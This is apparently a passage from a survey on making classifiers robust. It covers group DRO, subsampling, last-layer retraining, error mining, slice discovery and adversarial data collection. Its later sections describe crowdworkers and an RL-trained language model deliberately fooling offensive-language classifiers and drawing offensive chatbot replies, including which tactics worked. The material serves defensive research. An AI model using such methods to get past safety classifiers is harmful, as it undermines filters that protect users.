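Zhai and colleagues' theorems assume that training continues indefinitely and that the network fits its training data almost perfectly. But in the experiments of Sagawa and colleagues, group DRO made the most difference when a strong penalty or early stopping prevented such a close fit. The group weights then determined which groups the network fit well, and because generalization gaps were smaller, the improvement carried over to test data.

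A result on Waterbirds fits the theorems less neatly. Group DRO beat average-loss training by 17 points at convergence, although both networks had fit essentially all the training data. A possible reason is that the theorems describe the limit of endless training in very wide networks, and a ResNet50 trained for 300 passes through the data may still be far from that limit.

Zhai and colleagues also doubt that early stopping is a general remedy. They point to tests on real applications, including those in WILDS, where weighted methods did not significantly outperform training on average loss even with early stopping. Gains from weighted methods are most dependable when a developer knows the misleading clue and can define the groups by it.

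A developer can check which case applies by comparing the worst group's accuracy on training and held-out data. If training accuracy is near 100% and held-out accuracy is low, raising the group's weight will probably help little without stronger regularization, earlier stopping or different data. If training accuracy is also low, raising the weight can still reduce the group's training loss.

### Removing data instead of reweighting it

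A network can fit every training example in many ways, and if the weights don't determine which one it learns, something else must. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) argue in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* that training favors solutions that memorize as few examples as possible. Suppose that 2,700 of 3,000 training examples follow a misleading clue, and that the real feature gives the wrong answer for 20% of the examples. A network that relies on the clue has to memorize only the 300 exceptions, while one that relies on the real feature has to memorize 600, so training favors relying on the clue.

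They prove a version of this for linear classifiers when the examples that follow the clue outnumber the exceptions by at least 2,000 to 1. With enough extra dimensions for memorization, the worst-group error is at least 2/3, whether or not the developer reweights the groups. Without those dimensions, and in the limit of unlimited data, reweighting keeps the error below 1/4. In their CelebA experiments with reweighted groups, the smallest network had a worst-group test error of 25.6%, while the largest ones, which fit all the training data, had errors above 60%.

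Subsampling avoids this by discarding examples at random until every group is as small as the smallest one. In the example above, 300 examples that follow the clue would remain alongside the 300 exceptions. Relying on the clue still means memorizing 300 examples, but relying on the real feature now means memorizing only 120. On CelebA, a large network trained on a subsample of only 3.4% of the data had a worst-group error of 15.1%. Its average error was 11.1%, about the same as the small reweighted network's 11.3%.

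Idrissi and colleagues compared these methods on four datasets. For each method, they tried 50 random combinations of settings and ran each one five times. The table gives worst-group test accuracy. CivilComments is the set of online comments from the first section. Class balancing gives each class equal weight without using group labels.

| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Mean |
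|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 79.7% | 85.5% | 67.6% | 61.3% | 73.5% |
| Class balancing | 82.9% | 86.1% | 68.0% | 67.5% | 76.2% |
| Group reweighting | 84.3% | 87.6% | 69.6% | 72.0% | 78.4% |
| Group subsampling | 85.6% | 89.1% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 78.8% |
| Group DRO | 86.9% | 87.1% | 78.0% | 69.9% | 80.5% |

Group DRO was clearly better only on MultiNLI. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that balancing is too blunt there because negation words are a useful clue in only a small part of the data (about 7% of the training pairs contain one). Subsampling has to discard more than 95% of the pairs to break a correlation that most of them don't involve.

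Average-loss training also did far better here than in the earlier experiments, with worst-group accuracy of 79.7% on CelebA compared with 47.8%. Idrissi and colleagues searched a wider range of settings and chose the best by worst-group accuracy on validation data. When they chose by average accuracy instead, mean worst-group accuracy fell by 14.9 points for group DRO and 10.4 for subsampling. A validation set with group labels therefore improved worst-group accuracy more than any of the training methods did. Comparing group DRO with a carelessly tuned baseline will exaggerate what group DRO adds.

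Subsampling was also the least sensitive to regularization. Restricting the search to weak penalties and no early stopping lowered its score by 1.5 points, compared with 10.3 for group DRO and 12 for group reweighting. The theory predicts this because removing examples changes the solution even when the network fits all the data. One pass took a median of 5 minutes, compared with 39 for group DRO. Subsampling is sensible to try first, unless the smallest group has so few examples that a balanced set would be useless.

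### Retraining only the last layer

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) asked whether networks with poor worst-group accuracy had learned the right features. They trained one network on a version of Waterbirds in which every bird had its usual background. It got 38.4% of the worst group right on ordinary test images, but 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain gray. The network had learned to recognize the birds, but its final layer gave too much weight to the background.

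Their method replaces only the final layer of a network trained on average loss. They fit the new layer by logistic regression on held-out data with equal numbers of examples from each group, using a penalty that discourages reliance on irrelevant features. They repeat the fit on ten random balanced subsets and average the results.

| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
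|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 74.9% | 46.9% | 65.9% | 55.6% |
| Last layer retrained | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |

Retraining the last layer roughly matches group DRO, except on MultiNLI, and doesn't need group labels for the main training set. But it trains on the validation data. The Waterbirds validation set shows each type of bird equally often on land and water, and it has more than twice as many waterbirds on land as the training set. A developer whose validation data are as skewed as the training data would have fewer examples from the rare groups to retrain on.

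Retraining the final layer can't recover a feature that the network never learned. Kirichenko and colleagues built images with a handwritten digit above a photograph of a car or truck, where the digit always matched the vehicle in training. The digits were so much easier to learn that a new final layer could not reliably recover the vehicle from the network's features. In another test, they measured how often networks classify an image by its shape when its texture suggests a different answer. Retraining the final layer on images with altered textures raised this share from 21.4% to 34.0%, but training a whole network on those images raised it to 81.4%.

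*Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) tests last-layer retraining on medical data. Retraining could improve worst-group accuracy, but the classifier remained susceptible to misleading clues. *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise* (Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues, 2024) shows in theory and in experiments that wrong group labels harm last-layer retraining, whether the developer balances the groups by subsampling or by weighting.

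### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

*Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) lets the adversary alter the distribution within each group as well as the groups' shares. In one test, a model predicted whether people earn more than $50,000, with groups defined by race and income. The group of Black people earning more than that had 555 members, about 1% of the data.

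| Method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 54.7% | 8.2% |
| DRO without groups | 51.7% | 2.9% |
| Group DRO | 69.5% | 56.1% |
| Group DRO with uncertain groups | 71.5% | 61.3% |

Most of the improvement comes from knowing the groups. The new method's further gain of 5 points is less certain, because its results varied by about 6 points and group DRO's by about 4. DRO without groups did worse than average-loss training, which is consistent with the problems of reweighting single examples described earlier.

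*Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of species within the smallest Waterbirds group between training and testing. Worst-group accuracy fell notably for most established methods, while a method that allows for changes within groups held up well. High worst-group accuracy on the standard Waterbirds test may therefore not persist if the mix of species changes even moderately.

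Some goals may not require robust training. A classifier can return a set of possible labels instead of one, and coverage is the proportion of inputs for which the set contains the true label. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026) compares robust training with setting a separate threshold for each group when forming the sets. On Waterbirds and CelebA, separate thresholds worked better for raising the worst group's coverage. However, they don't make the classifier more accurate, and a group it often misclassifies may need larger, less useful sets.

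### Group weights in training language models

Developers of large language models apply the same idea to groups of training text or problems. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) groups problems by difficulty, measured by how often the model solves them, and re-sorts them during training. One version of the method gives more weight to groups that stay hard, and the other gives some groups more attempts per problem while keeping the average number of attempts fixed.

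The paper compared both versions with GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method that scores several answers to each problem against one another. On the Qwen3-Base models, changing the weights improved pass@8, the share of problems the model solves at least once in eight attempts, by up to 13.13%. Redistributing the attempts improved it by up to 10.64% without extra computation. These are the largest gains across several model sizes, and pass@8 measures how many problems the model can solve rather than its performance on the worst group. The paper did not test the two versions together.

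In pretraining, the groups can be sources of text, such as websites or books. *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron* (2026) continued the pretraining of Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B, a 1.3-billion-parameter model cut down from a larger one. The existing training method already adjusted the sources' weights with an exponential rule like the one in group DRO. The experiment replaced only that rule with one that adds a KL penalty and a step that extrapolates from earlier updates. The paper describes this test as preliminary and its theory as the main contribution.

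*STaR-DRO* (2026) reweights groups during supervised fine-tuning, when a model learns from examples of correct answers. It tracks each group's difficulty over time, raises the weight only of groups that remain difficult, and caps the weights. The paper proposes extending the method to learning from human preferences and to reasoning training, where some groups may also have weaker or noisier training signals. Noise is a risk for any such method because the adversary can keep choosing a group with unreliable labels, as the first section explained.

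## Finding failures in data already collected

Group DRO works only if someone has specified the groups. Often nobody has, but the developer can still search labeled examples or logs of the model's behavior in deployment for failure cases.

### Hard-negative mining

This kind of search became routine in object detection. One way to find cars in a photograph is to classify each window of the image as car or background. An image can yield 100,000 windows, nearly all of them background. Training on every window is impractical, so developers start with the cars and a small sample of background. They run the resulting classifier on the rest of the background, add the windows it mistakes for cars to the training set, and train again. These windows are called hard negatives.

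Felzenszwalb, Girshick and colleagues (2010), in *Object Detection with Discriminatively Trained Part Based Models*, proved that a version of this loop ends with exactly the classifier that training on the full dataset would produce. In the simplest case, the classifier is a linear support vector machine. It gives each input the score $\beta\cdot x$, and training minimizes

$$\frac12\lVert\beta\rVert^2+C\sum_i\max\big(0,\ 1-y_i\,\beta\cdot x_i\big)$$

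where $y_i$ is 1 for a car and $-1$ for background, and $C$ sets the weight of the errors. The loss in the sum, called the hinge loss, is zero once $y_i\,\beta\cdot x_i$ reaches 1. An example is hard if this product is below 1 and easy if it is above 1. The loop keeps a small cache of examples and repeats four steps:

1. Find the best $\beta$ for the examples in the cache.
2. Scan the full dataset, and stop if the cache already contains every hard example.
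3. Remove easy examples from the cache.
4. Add hard examples from the scan, including at least one new one.

When the loop stops, every example outside the cache has zero loss, so the objective is the same on the full dataset as on the cache. No other $\beta$ does better on the cache, and including the remaining examples cannot lower the objective, so no other $\beta$ does better on the full dataset either. The lowest achievable objective on the cache rises in every round, because removing easy examples leaves it unchanged and adding a hard one increases it. So no cache repeats, and since a finite dataset has only finitely many caches, the loop must stop.

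Suppose that inputs are single numbers, with one positive example at 2 and negatives at $-1$, $-3$ and $-5$, and that $C=2$. If the cache starts with 2 and $-5$, training gives $\beta=0.5$. The scan finds that the negative at $-1$ has a product of 0.5, so the loop adds it and can drop $-5$. Training now gives $\beta=1$, which leaves no hard examples and is the same value that training on all four examples would give. The first classifier had already put $-1$ in the correct class, so a loop that collected only misclassified examples would have stopped at $\beta=0.5$. The definition of a hard example therefore has to include correctly classified examples that are too close to the boundary.

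The proof requires an objective with a single optimum, an exact solution in each round and a loss that is exactly zero on easy examples. Cross-entropy never reaches zero, and a neural network's objective isn't convex, so the result doesn't apply to most current classifiers. Felzenszwalb and colleagues' detector also searched for the parts of each object, such as a car's wheels. For that model, the result holds only while the positions of the parts in the positive examples stay fixed. In practice, they ran a set number of rounds rather than continuing until the loop stopped on its own.

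Even when all the conditions hold, the result concerns computation, not robustness. The loop reaches the same solution as regularized average-loss training on the full dataset, so it has the same weaknesses. For example, if that solution neglects a rare group, the mined one does too. The proof also doesn't cover images from a new camera.

### Training twice

To change which classifier training produces, a developer can give the errors more weight. In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) use errors as a substitute for group labels. They first train a network on average loss for a limited time and collect the set $E$ of training examples that it gets wrong. They then train a new network to minimize

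$$\lambda\sum_{(x,y)\in E}\ell(\theta;x,y)+\sum_{(x,y)\notin E}\ell(\theta;x,y)$$

where $\lambda$ is how many times each error counts. The first network has to stop early, because one that fits all its training data leaves $E$ empty. On Waterbirds, the method worked well when the first network trained for 40 to 60 passes, and worse with fewer or more.

The table gives worst-group test accuracy. Group DRO is the only method here that uses group labels for the training data.

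| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 72.6% | 47.2% | 67.9% | 57.4% |
| CVaR | 75.9% | 64.4% | 68.0% | 60.5% |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |

On average, training twice closed 75% of the gap in worst-group accuracy between average-loss training and group DRO. It also lowered average accuracy, from 95.6% to 88.0% on CelebA. On CivilComments, balancing the two classes does about as well as training twice.

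Most of the examples in $E$ do not come from the worst group. On Waterbirds, $E$ contained 87.5% of the worst group, waterbirds on land, but that group made up only 19.1% of $E$. On MultiNLI, the worst group made up 2.2%. The method still helps because each worst group is only about 1% of the training data, so it is overrepresented in $E$, as are other groups with low accuracy. When Liu and colleagues replaced each Waterbirds error with a random example from the same group, worst-group accuracy fell only from 86.7% to 86%. So the gain came from the mix of groups in $E$, and it mattered little which examples represented each group.

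This may explain why training twice beat CVaR, which also upweights high-loss examples but reselects them at every step. During CVaR training on Waterbirds, the worst group's share of the upweighted examples swung between 1% and 10%. When Liu and colleagues updated $E$ while the second network trained, worst-group accuracy was 88.6% with updates every 50 passes and 77.1% with updates every 10.

The method does need group labels for a validation set, to choose $\lambda$, the stopping time and the strength of regularization. When Liu and colleagues chose these settings by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell to 62.5% on Waterbirds and 40.6% on CelebA. Both figures are below the table's figures for average-loss training, which was tuned with group labels. On Waterbirds, a validation set of 119 labeled examples was enough, but halving it reduced worst-group accuracy to 76.0%. Someone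 still has to know what the groups are before labeling the examples.

### Clustering the errors

Slice discovery methods search for the groups themselves. A slice is a set of examples that share some attribute, and an error slice is one on which the classifier does badly. For example, classifiers trained to detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays can learn to rely on the chest drain that doctors insert as treatment. They then miss collapsed lungs in patients who have no drain, and hospital records may not include which X-rays show a drain.

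Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) built a slice discovery method called *Domino*. It converts each input into a vector, its embedding, using a model such as CLIP that places images and text in the same space. It then fits a mixture of clusters to the embeddings $z$, the true labels $y$ and the classifier's predictions $\hat y$, by maximizing the likelihood

$$\prod_i\ \sum_j\ p_j\,P_j(z_i)\,\big[P_j(y_i)\,P_j(\hat y_i)\big]^{\gamma}$$

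where $p_j$ is the share of cluster $j$ and $P_j$ gives the probabilities within it. A larger $\gamma$ favors clusters with one kind of error, such as false negatives, and a smaller one favors clusters whose inputs look alike. To describe a cluster, Domino takes its average embedding, subtracts that of its most common class, and picks the phrase from a long list whose embedding matches the result best.

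Eyuboglu and colleagues tested this on 1,235 combinations of a dataset, a classifier and a known error slice, drawn from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Some slices were rare in training, some broke a misleading correlation, and some had many wrong labels. Domino found 36% of all the slices, while earlier methods found at most 23%. On photographs, Domino ranked the slice's correct name, or a synonym, first in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the kind of slice. For slices that broke a correlation, however, simply sorting the examples by true and predicted class worked better than Domino's clustering.

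A method that misses most of the known slices can't show that a classifier has no other slices. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that such tools could give developers a false sense of security, and recommend that they keep testing on representative, accurately labeled data.

A cluster can also have a high error rate by chance. Suppose a classifier gets 10% of inputs wrong at random, and a developer divides 10,000 inputs into 100 clusters of 100. The worst cluster will typically have an error rate of about 18%, although no cluster is harder than any other. Using the errors to form the clusters, as Domino does, makes this problem worse unless the developer measures the error rate on fresh data.

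A cluster whose members clearly have something in common can still lead people to the wrong conclusion. If 20 missed stop signs are all in snow, the detector may still find most stop signs in snow. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested how often this happens. They showed 15 people 40 slices from Domino and another algorithm, PlaneSpot, and asked them to describe the group on which the model did badly. They then collected new images that fit each description and checked whether the model's accuracy on them was lower than on the class as a whole.

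People's descriptions were more likely to be right when they saw slices from the algorithms than when they saw random errors. But the number of images in a slice that fit a person's description was not significantly associated with whether the description was right. Different people often described the same slice differently. A developer should therefore treat a description as a hypothesis and test it on new examples before paying for more data of that kind.

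Newer methods try to filter out the artifacts. *CB-SLICE* (2026) ranks slices by how consistent their wrong predictions are and how tightly their members cluster, because some slices reflect only noise. Given what Johnson and colleagues found, a high rank can't replace a test on new data. *GH-ESD* (2025) avoids sharp boundaries between slices, which make the results sensitive to noise. It starts from a stated hypothesis, scores how strongly each example fits it, and checks whether errors become more common as the score rises. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025) has a person confirm whether selected examples belong to a suspected slice. It then uses the answers to refine the slice and choose the next examples. Its experiments are on classifying toxic text.

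### Failures in deployment logs

Deployment logs can reveal failures missing from the original dataset. In *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs*, Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal (2025) sort recorded robot failures into types without a predefined list. A vision-language model uses frames from before and after each failure to write a probable cause. A language model groups these explanations several times, using differently worded instructions, and merges the results into one set of categories. It then assigns each failure to the categories that fit, or marks it as an outlier.

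Gupta and colleagues used the categories to improve a robot that steers through offices using a camera. Its collisions in a simulated building fell into types such as thin protruding objects, blank walls and gaps that were too narrow. They collected 40,000 more training samples in places with these features and continued training the robot's policy, the network that turns camera images into movement commands. The failure rate fell from 46% to 18%, but only to 34% when they collected the 40,000 samples uniformly instead.

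The model in this experiment is a policy, not a classifier. Each of its commands affects what the camera sees next, and a failure is a collision at some point along a route, so the size of the improvement may not carry over to a classifier. Targeted collection beat uniform collection, but Gupta and colleagues did not test a simpler way of targeting, such as collecting data near where the robot had crashed, so it is unclear how much the categories contributed.

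The written explanations can be wrong too. A language model judged that the explanations agreed with an expert's for 76% of 100 simulated failures in kitchen tasks and 57% of 30 recorded failures of a real robot. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the models can give plausible but incorrect causes and that no single set of categories is the right one.

### When the label is the mistake

Searching labeled data for a classifier's errors also turns up examples whose labels are wrong. Suppose that 2% of the labels in a two-class dataset of 10,000 held-out examples are wrong, and that the classifier gives the true class 97% of the time, whether or not the label is right. It disagrees with the label on 294 correctly labeled examples, which are real errors, and on 194 mislabeled ones, where its answer was right. Mislabeled examples are therefore 40% of the apparent errors, and this share rises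 to 67% if the classifier's accuracy improves to 99%. The search becomes less reliable as the classifier gets better, and retraining with extra weight on everything it finds would increasingly train the classifier to repeat labeling mistakes.

In their DORO paper, Zhai and colleagues measured this effect for training that concentrates on high losses, using COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether a defendant will commit another crime within two years. On the original data, CVaR and chi-squared DRO were less accurate than average-loss training, and their accuracy fluctuated during training. The researchers then trained a network on average loss, removed the 200 examples with the highest loss, and repeated this until they had removed 1,000 of the 5,049 examples. On the remaining data, both DRO methods were stable and performed well. Flipping 20% of the remaining labels made both DRO methods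 much worse again but only slightly affected average-loss training.

DORO's remedy is to ignore the very highest losses. In each batch of training data, it sorts the examples by loss, drops the top fraction $\epsilon$, and applies CVaR or chi-squared DRO to the rest. The dropped examples stay in the dataset and can count again later if their losses fall. Worst-group test accuracy improved in every comparison:

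| Method | COMPAS | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 68.8% | 53.9% | 64.6% |
| CVaR | 68.2% | 66.4% | 63.9% |
| CVaR with DORO | 69.1% | 72.2% | 68.0% |
| Chi-squared | 67.3% | 67.8% | 65.6% |
| Chi-squared with DORO | 69.2% | 68.3% | 67.2% |

Some of these gains are within the uncertainty of the measurements, including the half point for chi-squared DRO on CelebA.

A high loss can mean either a wrong label or a rare case that the classifier has not learned. The smallest group in this CelebA test was about 0.8% of the data. The best value of $\epsilon$ was 0.5%, enough to discard more than half of that group if its members had the highest losses. Larger values eventually reduced worst-group accuracy, as expected if DORO had begun to drop real rare cases. Zhai and colleagues chose $\epsilon$ using validation data with group labels, and found no satisfactory way to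 choose a model without those labels.

Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025) point out in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* that DORO's guarantees apply to the exact minimizer of its risk, and that nobody has shown that DORO's algorithm finds or approximates that minimizer. Their own algorithm, which has a proven error bound, trains against a Wasserstein adversary and at each step replaces an ordinary average over the training inputs with an estimate that a small fraction of bad examples can't move far. If someone has corrupted a fraction $\epsilon$ of the data, the resulting worst-case loss exceeds the best achievable one by at most a constant times $\sqrt\epsilon$. The proof covers linear models with convex losses of limited slope, not neural networks.

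Having people check the labels is often practical for a mined set of a few hundred examples. In the example above, they would review 488 examples instead of 10,000 and find 194 of the 200 wrong labels. They would miss the other six because the classifier predicted the same wrong labels.

### Errors made with confidence

The logs of a deployed classifier usually contain no true labels, and its mistakes may go unnoticed. Users may complain when a filter blocks a harmless comment, but they may not report a toxic comment that it lets through (a false negative). Many systems send a case to a human reviewer only when the classifier's confidence, the highest probability it assigns to any class, is low, so reviewers never get to label the errors it makes with high confidence.

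*A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) explains why confidence alone misses some of these errors. The last layer of an image classifier receives a long list of numbers, called features, and confidence reduces them to one number. In a common network with 768 features, a small change to the features in any of 767 independent directions has almost no effect on confidence. An input can therefore differ from everything in its predicted class without lowering the classifier's confidence.

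Their detector, CANARY, looks for such differences without any retraining. It takes the features of correctly classified training images and removes the 512 directions in which they vary most, because differences in these directions mostly repeat what confidence already measures. In the remaining directions, it measures how far a new image is from the 100th nearest training image of the predicted class. It then converts this distance and the classifier's confidence into percentile scores, $s_r$ and $s_m$, that are higher for more typical and more confident inputs, and combines them as

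$$w\log s_m+(1-w)\log s_r$$

The weight $w$ comes from ordinary validation data and was between 0.70 and 0.95 for the main networks, so confidence still makes up most of the score.

Shin and Kim tested five networks on 77 kinds of shifted images each, such as blurred photographs and drawings. CANARY ranked errors at least as well as confidence alone in 382 of the 385 cases, and the three exceptions were within the noise. The average gains were small. AUROC, which here measures how well the score ranks correct answers above wrong ones, rose from 0.854 to 0.855 for one of the strongest networks and from 0.832 to 0.841 for the weakest. CANARY takes little effort to add to a review process, but it still ranks many errors among the correct answers.

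This method also misses errors on inputs that look typical of the wrong class in every feature, because both distance and confidence then suggest that the answer is right. Shin and Kim propose adding signals from outside these features, such as checks on the raw image. A developer can also have people label a random sample of accepted answers, which can uncover confident errors that every automatic score misses.

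## Creating new failures and retraining in rounds

An adversary can find failures that no recorded input has triggered by writing new inputs and trying them on the current classifier. Someone checks the labels, the developer retrains the classifier on the new examples, and the adversary starts again on the new version.

### Three rounds against an offensive-language classifier

In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) ran this loop on a classifier of offensive messages. They started with a BERT network trained on about 115,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Crowdworkers, people paid online for small tasks, then tried to write messages they considered offensive but the classifier would mark as safe. They saw each result immediately and could score up to five points, with two tries at each point. After collecting 1,000 successful messages,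 the researchers retrained the classifier on them, together with the Wikipedia comments and some friendly conversation as safe examples. From the second round on, a message counted as successful only if both the original classifier and the latest one marked it as safe.

The workers' average score fell from 4.56 out of 5 in the first round to 2.56 in the second and 1.6 in the third. Their messages also became less obviously offensive. At most 3% contained profanity, compared with 18% of the 3,000 offensive messages that other workers wrote without trying to fool a classifier. More of the messages written to fool the classifier relied on negation, figures of speech or knowledge of the world.

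The table compares classifiers trained on the two kinds of message. It gives the F1 score for the offensive class. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged messages that are offensive) and recall (the share of offensive messages that the classifier flags), and a perfect score is 100.

| Test messages | Original classifier | With ordinary messages | With adversarial messages |
|---|---|---|---|
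| Wikipedia comments | 83.3 | 82.1 | 78.0 |
| Written with no classifier to beat | 68.1 | 88.0 | 83.7 |
| Adversarial, round 1 | 0 | 68.6 | 78.2 |
| Adversarial, round 2 | 0 | 31.8 | 62.1 |
| Adversarial, round 3 | 0 | 13.7 | 59.9 |

The original classifier's zeros are uninformative, because a message entered the adversarial test only if it fooled that classifier. Attackers never targeted the classifier trained on ordinary messages, so its score of 13.7 shows how little ordinary data protected it against third-round attacks.

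Retraining also made the classifier flag more harmless comments. On the Wikipedia test, recall rose from 81.5% to 86.1%, but precision fell from 85.3% to 71.4%, meaning that 29 of every 100 flagged comments were harmless, up from 15. A likely reason is that the workers wrote only offensive messages, so the training data contained many disguised insults but few harmless messages that resembled them.

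In *Learning from the Worst* (2020), a later project on hate speech, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues had annotators try to make a classifier miss hateful text and flag text that wasn't hateful. They collected about 40,000 entries over four rounds, and 54% of the entries were hateful. About 15,000 were perturbations, made by changing an entry just enough to reverse its label. Classifiers from later rounds were harder to trick and did better on HateCheck, a separate set of diagnostic tests.

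### Who attacks, and what they may write

Vidgen and colleagues' hate-speech project was one of the first four tasks on Dynabench, a website where people try to fool current models. Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) report in *Dynabench* that each task had run for two to four rounds and gathered between about 20,000 and 170,000 examples. The hate-speech task used trained analysts, who received regular feedback, instead of crowdworkers, and 43.9% of their entries were confirmed classifier errors. Kiela and colleagues expected specialists to become essential as models improved and untrained workers ran out of ideas.

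Tools can make people more effective at finding failures. Dynabench can show an annotator which words most influenced a prediction, and the injury-classifier project described in the next section gave its attackers software to help them alter text.

A developer also has to decide how realistic the inputs must be. Text that people write to beat a model can look unlike anything a user would send. In Dynabench's sentiment task, some workers edited sentences from real reviews and others wrote their own, and the edited sentences were more linguistically varied. Realism matters most if the classifier will serve ordinary users. If attackers can submit anything, requiring realistic inputs from hired adversaries leaves some possible attacks unexplored.

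Dinan and colleagues found that such a rule can leave many failures undetected. After the third round, they let workers reply to a short conversation instead of writing a single message. A reply can be harmless by itself but cruel as an answer to a particular question. The workers' average score rose from 1.6 to 2.89, even though the researchers had by then also retrained the classifier on the third round's attacks.

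### Disputed labels and the mix of data

In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) applied the loop on a larger scale to the MultiNLI task of deciding whether a passage entails a sentence, contradicts it or does neither. Each worker received a passage and a target label, and wrote sentences until the classifier got one wrong or the worker ran out of tries. Two other people checked each apparent error, and a third broke ties. The checkers could overrule the target label, and the researchers discarded examples that remained in dispute.

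| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples collected | 16,946 | 45,460 | 100,459 |
| Apparent errors | 29.7% | 16.6% | 17.5% |
| Confirmed errors | 18.3% | 8.1% | 8.6% |
| Mean tries per confirmed error | 3.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 |

The third round added passages from news, fiction and other sources. On Wikipedia passages alone, the rate of confirmed errors fell to 6.9%.

Checkers confirmed 62% of the apparent errors in the first round but only about half in later rounds. As a classifier improves, a larger share of its apparent errors are really labeling mistakes, which also happens in searches of existing data. The checking was worthwhile because confirmed errors were much more useful for training than unconfirmed ones. In the later rounds, classifiers trained only on unconfirmed errors did no better than chance.

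Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, used a stricter rule. At least three people labeled each example without seeing the writer's label. If they disagreed, two more voted, and the example stayed only if four of the five agreed. Strict rules also remove inputs that reasonable people label differently. A developer who cares about those inputs needs a more detailed definition of the classes.

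The new examples work best alongside the old data. Nie and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on different combinations, with these accuracies:

| Training data | SNLI | MultiNLI | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.6% | 90.8% | 47.6% | 25.4% | 22.1% |
| Adversarial | 83.5% | 86.3% | 71.3% | 43.3% | 43.0% |
| Both | 92.6% | 91.0% | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% |

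SNLI is another ordinary dataset for the same task, and the last row also includes some fact-checking data. When the researchers replaced part of the ordinary data with the same amount of adversarial data, first-round accuracy rose from 48.0% to 73.3%, with no loss on the ordinary tests, so the benefit did not come just from having more examples.

Training on one round helped much less on the next. BERT is the fairer test because the workers in the last two rounds were attacking RoBERTa. Adding the first round's data raised BERT's accuracy on the second round from 28.9% to 32.6%. Adding the first two rounds raised its accuracy on the third from 28.8% to 33.4%, which is about chance. Some of this weakness is expected, because the workers had selected examples that still fooled a model trained on the earlier data. Even so, a model's good results on old attacks are weak evidence of how it will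 do on new ones.

### When to retrain, and from where

Dinan and colleagues retrained after every 1,000 successful attacks, Nie and colleagues after tens of thousands of examples, and Wallace and colleagues retrained about once a day, after 550 examples. Frequent retraining keeps the adversary from repeating a trick that already works, but it takes more computation and gives each new classifier fewer new examples.

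Retraining a classifier on only the latest attacks can make it vulnerable to earlier ones again, so that it cycles between weaknesses. In *DynaSent*, Potts, Wu and colleagues (2021) argue for training a new model from scratch in each round instead of repeatedly fine-tuning the previous one. Kiela and colleagues recommend testing on every past round and on good fixed test sets, to catch old failures that return after retraining.

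The adversary may also find faults specific to one model. To counter this, Nie and colleagues trained several copies of the model from different random starting points and gave workers a randomly chosen copy on each turn. This helped only partly. After training on all the data, RoBERTa scored 44.4% on the third round, while XLNet, a network of a different design, scored 48.3%.

Each checked example cost about $1.00, compared with $0.50 for SNLI and $0.64 for MultiNLI, according to figures Kiela and colleagues got from the datasets' creators. The cost is likely to rise as classifiers improve, because more of the paid attempts to fool them will fail.

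### Language models as the adversary

A language model can attempt far more attacks than people can. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used a language model to attack a chatbot with 280 billion parameters. The attacking model wrote a question, the chatbot replied, and a smaller classifier judged whether the reply was offensive. Half a million questions, generated from a one-line instruction, produced 18,444 offensive replies, a rate of 3.7%.

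Perez and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to reward the attacker for drawing offensive replies. To keep it from repeating one successful question, they added a penalty, weighted by $\alpha$, for moving away from its earlier behavior. At $\alpha=0.3$, more than 40% of questions drew an offensive reply, but 78% contained the word "invisible" because the attacker kept generating questions about what the chatbot would do if it were invisible. At $\alpha=0.4$, its questions were about as varied and as effective as those written by paid human adversaries.

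A high success rate can be misleading, because thousands of near-copies of one question add little to a training set. People and models also found different failures. Of the 100 phrases most associated with offensive replies, 37 did not appear in the human adversaries' dataset.

In this study, the chatbot was the target and the classifier judged its replies. When the classifier is the target, the correct label can't come from the classifier itself. It has to come from people, a more reliable model or the way the input was made. For example, an attacker can rephrase a labeled request and keep its label, though someone should check that the meaning hasn't changed. A classifier used as the judge can also miss a whole category of failures, so Perez and colleagues recommend lowering its threshold to catch more of them and having people review what it flags.

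### Does the training help beyond the attacks?

In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) raised doubts about this approach. They randomly assigned workers to write questions about Wikipedia passages, either normally or with a bonus for fooling a model. They then trained models on equal numbers of questions from each group and tested them on 12 datasets from other sources. BERT did significantly better on nine of the 12 when trained on the normal questions.

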